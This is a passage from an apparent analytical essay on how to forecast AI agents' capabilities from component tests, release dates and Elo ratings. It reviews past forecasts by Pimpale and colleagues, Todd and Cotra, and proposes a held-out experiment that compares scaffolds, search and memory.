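Adding a margin to the test score works best for computing budgets. On the cyber ranges, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of completed steps by up to 59%. A tester who could run only the smaller budget could add 59% to Opus 4.6's average of 9.8 steps and get 15.6, close to the 16 that the Institute reported. Every safety assessment should include this margin, because an attacker needs no special skill to use more tokens. The gains showed no sign of levelling off. If each tenfold increase adds about six steps, a billion tokens would bring Opus 4.6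 to about 22, so the right margin depends on how many tokens an attacker can use.

It is harder to allow for new scaffolds. When three Claude models moved from CORE-Agent to Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, their scores changed by −9, 14 and 18 points. A cautious tester might have used the largest gain, 18 points, as the margin for Opus 4.5, which would have been too small because that model gained 36. A longer record of such gains would help, but it would still cover only old scaffolds, and the newest models may gain the most.

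Testing more often reduces the margin a company needs. If an ability doubles every four months, the margin has to allow for growth by a factor of 2.8 when tests are six months apart, but only 1.7 when they are three months apart. More frequent tests can be less thorough, though. Anthropic moved from a three-month to a six-month interval in 2024 because the shorter one left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. Retesting also helps only if the company can still act on a bad result. A company can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so the margin it sets before release has to cover any scaffold built later.

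For some abilities, this question may soon stop mattering because the scores are no longer low. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgment than it would like.

A company doesn't need to know the exact margin if it treats a model as dangerous whenever it can't show otherwise. Anthropic's 2025 policy included this rule. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a similar approach to Astra, a model then in development. After early tests in August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the highest level of cyber capability in its framework, which includes carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets with almost no human direction. It hadn't established that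 Astra could do this, but it tightened security and paused internal work with the model wherever that work didn't yet meet the new requirements.

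## How to test a forecast, and how past forecasts have done

A company that treats a model as dangerous until it can show otherwise, as OpenAI did with Astra, can act without an accurate forecast. Most other decisions about agents depend on one, so it matters how well a forecasting method does on results it had no chance to learn from. Researchers check this in five main ways, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

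| Design | What stays hidden from the forecaster | What can still flatter the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation on known models | Nothing | Chance patterns in the data |
| Leaving out one model | That model's agent score | Close relatives of the model |
| Leaving out a whole family | Every agent score from one developer | Results from later models |
| Backtest by date | All later results | The researcher's own knowledge of what happened |
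| Forecast published in advance | The result, which doesn't exist yet | Vague wording, or silence about forecasts that failed |

The order is only rough. For example, a backtest can leave older related models in the data, so the best test of a method would combine several designs.

### Fitting models whose scores are known

With enough questions to choose from, a formula can match almost any set of scores. Song and colleagues compared PACE with the lasso and a similar method, ridge regression. On SWE-bench Verified, the lasso reproduced the scores of all 14 models with an average error that rounds to zero, and ranked the models in the right order. When the researchers left out each model in turn and predicted its score from the others, the average error rose to 2.8 points and the rank correlation fell from 1.00 to 0.15.

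PACE lost much less accuracy than its two rivals when predicting models left out of the fitting. Its average error across the four agent benchmarks was 2.9 points on the models used to fit it and 3.8 on those left out. It predicted the new models better than either rival, even though both rivals fit the known models more closely. A near-perfect fit is a reason for suspicion when a formula has more predictors than models.

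### How related models leak information

Leaving out one model is a fairer test, but models from the same developer often share training data and methods. They can therefore have similar agent scores whatever the component tests measure.

In a hypothetical example, four developers have two models each, and the pairs score 40 and 42, 50 and 52, 60 and 62, and 70 and 72 on an agent test. If the tester removes one model, a formula that only identifies the developer can use the score of that developer's other model as its prediction, which is off by just two points. If the tester removes both of a developer's models, that score is no longer available, and predicting the average of the other six models is off by about 13 points on average.

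PACE's rule allows this kind of leak. When Song and colleagues left out MiniMax M2.5, for example, MiniMax M2.1 stayed in the data. Only DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 4.7 and Qwen3 Coder had no relative among the 14 models. Guo and colleagues divided their 15 models into eight families and left out one whole family at a time. To forecast Claude Opus 5, they also removed Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, so the forecast was based only on other developers' models.

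Component scores predicted agents' performance less well in the banking study than in PACE, and the stricter rule may be one reason. The studies also used different models, component tests and agent tasks, so comparing them can't show whether the rule made a difference. Rerunning PACE with whole families left out would show this, and it would take little work because all the scores already exist.

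The right rule depends on who needs the forecast. A developer testing the next version of its own model will always have related models to learn from, so PACE's rule is reasonable there. A customer considering a new company's first model has no related models to learn from and needs the stricter rule.

Information can also leak through a method's settings. In the banking study, Guo and colleagues tuned their regression on the same models it then forecast. Choosing the setting without data from the model family being forecast removed more than half of the component scores' advantage over guessing the average task score.

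### Few models and close scores

Fourteen or fifteen models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By a standard approximation, PACE's rank correlation of 0.67 on SWE-bench Verified is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.9. For the banking study's 0.42, the range is roughly −0.1 to 0.8. Both calculations treat the models as independent, but some are related, so the real uncertainty is larger.

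The lasso's predictions of SWE-bench Verified scores were off by only 2.8 points, yet it ranked the models hardly better than chance. The error was small because the models' scores were close together. An error in points is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline for comparison.

The average score is the easiest baseline to beat. Release date is harder to beat because newer models are usually better, and using it requires no testing. Song and colleagues compared PACE with the two regression methods and with running a random sample of the agent tasks. The random sample cost about 100 times as much as PACE for the same accuracy. They didn't compare PACE with release date, so it's unclear how much of its accuracy release date alone could have provided.

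### Six methods and 38 models

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They tested six forecasting methods on old data, then published forecasts for agents almost a year ahead.

The methods predict a benchmark score from either a model's release date or the amount of computing used to train it. Some predict the score directly with an S-shaped curve. The others first predict a measure of general ability and then use that to predict the score. This measure is either the first principal component of the model's scores on other benchmarks or its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models and pick the better one. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

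The route from release date through Elo has two formulas:

Elo = *c* × date + *d*

score = σ(*e* × Elo + *f*).

The numbers *c*, *d*, *e* and *f* come from past data. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the straight line only to frontier models, meaning models that no earlier release had beaten. They fitted the S-curve to all the models, because they assumed that ability turns into benchmark scores in the same way for weak and strong models.

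For the backtest, they took 38 models from a public leaderboard with six question benchmarks, including hard maths, graduate-level science and following instructions. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the oldest group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. They calculated the principal component without the benchmark they wanted to predict.

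They measured accuracy by root-mean-square error, which squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root, so that large misses count more. They began with the last step alone, and asked how well a benchmark score follows from something already known about the model:

| What the forecaster knows about the model | Error, in points |
|---|---|
| Principal component of its other scores | 6.8 |
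| Elo rating | 8.0 |
| Training computing | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

Forecasts based on component scores had less than half the error of forecasts based on release date. This is good evidence that tests of separate skills are more useful for forecasting than release date, but here they were used only to predict results on other tests of separate skills.

The complete methods had to predict frontier models from date or computing alone:

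| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from computing | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through Elo | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through the principal component | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Adding a measure of general ability as an intermediate step improved forecasts based on release date. But using Elo as that step made forecasts based on computing much worse, so the extra step doesn't always help. These figures are also noisy, because few models counted as frontier models.

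For their agent forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues chose to predict Elo from release date and then performance from Elo, although this method came second. Almost every public frontier model has a release date and an Elo rating, but developers often keep the amount of computing secret, and many models lack some benchmark scores.

The method passed its backtest, but the backtest was easier than the forecasts because some of its test periods lasted only about two months and none of its benchmarks involved agents.

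### The forecasts for January 2026

To connect Elo with agent scores, Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. Their simple scaffold gave the models a command line, a Python tool and a file editor, and limited each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. For RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, they used METR's scores for eight models.

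They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. The low forecast used only their simple scaffold, while the high one added the best results from public leaderboards. The difference was already large for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

| Benchmark | Low forecast, January 2026 | High forecast, January 2026 | Later milestone, with 95% interval |
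|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The milestones for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume high elicitation. On RE-Bench, a score of 1.0 matches the human experts. The forecast interval for reaching that score spans almost eight years, which fairly reflects the uncertainty but means that hardly any result could contradict the forecast.

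In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5. The high forecast of 87% was about six points too high, or a little less if a better agent appeared before the end of January. (The paper's list of contributions gives 85%, which would make the miss about four points.) This is a good result for a forecast made almost a year ahead, since someone who had expected no progress beyond 62.2% would have missed by 19 points.

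Flaws in the benchmark may explain part of the error. The S-curve assumes agents can eventually score 100%, but OpenAI's later audit found material flaws in about 82 of the 500 tasks. If ordinary correct fixes failed on all 82, an agent that hadn't memorised the expected answers could score no more than about 84%. Even a forecaster who predicted the models' ability perfectly could therefore have predicted too high a score.

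The low forecast of 54% applies to only one scaffold, so it needs a different comparison. Newer minimal scaffolds aren't a fair substitute. Liu and Han found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent, and a limit of 50 messages would have cut such runs short. Pimpale and colleagues published their code, so a tester could score the forecast properly by running Opus 4.5 in the original scaffold.

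A Cybench score that counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds can't test a forecast for a single attempt. Testing the RE-Bench forecast of 0.73 requires the average score on the same tasks. METR now includes those tasks in a larger set and reports the combined result as a time horizon, which can't be compared with the forecast.

#### Which step went wrong?

A forecast made in two steps can fail at either one. The models may turn out more or less able than expected, or the curve from ability to agent scores may be wrong. To separate the errors, a tester puts the models' actual Elo rating into the old curve:

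total error = (forecast − curve's score at the actual Elo) + (curve's score at the actual Elo − actual score).

The forecast of 87% was about six points above the result of 80.9%, and the error could have come from the predicted rating, the curve that converts ratings to scores, or both. Suppose that 50 Elo points add 0.5 to the log-odds of success. If the best model's rating was 50 points higher than predicted, the old curve would give it 92%, so the ability forecast was 5 points too low on the benchmark's scale and the curve was 11 points too high. If the rating was instead 50 points lower than predicted, the curve would give 80%, and almost the whole miss would come from overestimating the model.

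With real ratings, the tester also has to allow for changes in Chatbot Arena. An Elo rating is meaningful only relative to the other models on the site, so the tester can't simply plug a 2026 rating into a curve fitted in 2025. A safer approach is to measure the new model's lead over an older one that appears in both sets of ratings.

The backtest's error was 8.0 points using the actual Elo rating and 9.5 points using a rating predicted from the release date. This weakly suggests that most of the error came from the step from Elo rating to benchmark score, although the first figure covers all models and the second only frontier ones.

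For agents, the ability forecast may have been too low, because Pimpale and colleagues fitted it mostly to models that predate the spread of training for long reasoning. They warned that progress might speed up. If it did, and the high forecast still came out too high, the curve from Elo to agent scores must have been too high by more than six points.

### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

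Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares forecasts by researchers, company leaders, expert forecasters and Todd himself with what happened. Most of the forecasts predicted too little progress.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
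| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |

Todd gives two main reasons for the misses. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd had often put forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Second, Todd had treated small gains on hard tests as small gains in ability. On the log-odds scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is about 0.7, almost as much as a rise from 10% to 20%, which is 0.8. A rise from 10% to 12%, also two percentage points, is only 0.2. A forecaster who thinks in percentage points will tend to underestimate the steep part of an S-curve.

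These misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro show that people predicted the test scores badly. Both tests mostly measure separate skills, so the misses don't show whether such tests predict what agents can do. They still matter to anyone who forecasts agents from expected future component scores, because an error in those scores carries over to the agent forecast.

One of Todd's forecasts concerns the step from tests to real work. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open maths problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by the end of 2027. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to rise more slowly than they did, and had also suspected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries. Only the suspicion about the gap concerns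 whether component tests predict real work, and the tests were a better guide than Todd had feared. This is some evidence in favour of component tests, but it's one case, and nobody had published a formula for turning FrontierMath scores into a chance of solving an open problem.

### Faster progress that is harder to measure

Sometimes the result is too uncertain to settle whether a forecast was right. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, revisits a forecast from 14 January 2026. It gave a median of 24 hours for the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time of the forecast, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours.

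Within two months, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too conservative. But METR's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because it had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

That interval is so wide that Opus 4.6 could have been hardly better than Opus 4.5, or could already have passed the 40 hours that Cotra had thought unlikely even by December.

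On METR's original plot, horizons doubled about every four months, and at that rate the interval covers more than 14 months of progress. Two forecasts more than a year apart could both have fit within it, so it makes sense to wait for a better measurement before calling either forecast wrong.

In a November 2025 safety forecast, METR put the 97.5th percentile of its time horizon projections for OpenAI's models in April 2026 at 13 hours and 25 minutes. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 came close to that in February 2026. The forecast covered only OpenAI, so the Opus result doesn't refute it, but a company that had treated the figure as an industry-wide limit would have had very little margin left.

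*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's newer results for public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially. The update added much longer tasks, and some that require judgement and are harder to score. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

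METR measured performance on whole tasks, so its results don't show whether component scores could have predicted that performance. The results on judgement tasks do point to a likely weakness in such predictions. Most component tests have answers that a program can check, as do the tasks on which models have improved fastest. A formula fitted to checkable agent tasks could accurately predict results on other checkable tasks but overestimate success at work such as choosing a research direction.

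### An experiment that could separate the three views

Past forecasts have not settled the main dispute because none of them combined component scores, several scaffolds and unseen developers in one test. A single experiment could combine all three at a manageable cost.

Take 12 models, two from each of six developers, and three scaffolds. Run each model in each scaffold with a search tool on or off and long-term memory on or off. That makes

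12 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 systems.

Each system attempts the same 100 tasks three times. Some tasks need information from the web, and some depend on work from an earlier session, so that search and memory can affect the results. This makes 43,200 runs in total, which would cost about $80,000 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of about $1.84 per run.

Every model has 12 possible configurations of scaffold, search and memory. The tester sets aside three of them, one per scaffold, chosen so that every pair of parts still appears together somewhere in the rest. The tester also sets aside all four models from two developers. The 144 systems then fall into four groups:

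| | Nine familiar configurations | Three new configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models from four familiar developers | 72 systems, used to fit the formulas | 24 systems |
| Four models from two new developers | 36 systems | 12 systems |

The work has to happen in this order:

1. Give all 12 models the component tests. These should include ordinary questions on coding, tool calls, planning and long documents, as well as short tests that start in the middle of a task and measure recovery and the use of a retrieved memory.
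2. Run the 72 systems in the first group and fit the formulas to their results.
3. Publish a predicted score and an interval for each of the other 72 systems, along with the code and the rule for deciding which formula won.
4. Run those systems and score the predictions.

The test includes a fair forecast for each view. For the view that one general ability predicts how agents perform, the forecast uses one number per model from the component tests, plus an average adjustment for each part of the configuration. For the view that a system's ability follows from its parts, the forecast uses separate skill scores, ratings of what each task demands, and a rule for how search and memory change those demands. For the view that only the assembled system should be tested, the forecast uses each new system's score on 25 of the tasks to predict its results on the other 75.

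All the forecasts should predict scores on those same 75 tasks. The baselines are the average score in the first group and a curve fitted to release dates. The forecasts should also be compared with the short trial, which is hard to beat but far from perfect. If a system always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, its score on 25 random tasks will differ from its score on the other 75 by about nine percentage points on average.

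These invented results show the average miss, in points, that each view would lead us to expect:

| Forecast | If one general ability is enough | If the parts and a rule are enough | If only the assembled system will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Release date | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| One general number | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| Separate skills and a rule | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| Short trial of 25 tasks | 9 | 9 | 9 |

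The general view would gain support if a single number predicted results as well as the full profile of skills, for both new and familiar developers. If the profile predicted clearly better, especially in the three new configurations, that would favour predicting from separate skills. If the short trial predicted better than release date but neither the single number nor the profile did, testers would have good reason to run every system.

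Component scores may well predict how new models perform in familiar configurations but fail when search and memory are combined for the first time. The tester should report the three unseen groups separately, because a good average could hide that failure. A formula that fails only in new configurations could still help a company that never changes its scaffold.

The tester should also say in advance how large a difference counts. One reasonable rule is that a formula has to beat every baseline by at least two points on average, and do so for both new developers. Without the second condition, a lucky result for one developer could decide the test.

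Two developers are still a very small sample, so after scoring the published predictions, the tester can rerun the frozen code, leaving out a different one of the 15 possible pairs of developers each time. This needs no new agent runs, but it is weaker evidence than the original predictions because everyone knows the results by then. Six months later, the tester could do a better check by publishing predictions for models released since, then running those models in the three configurations not used in the fitting.
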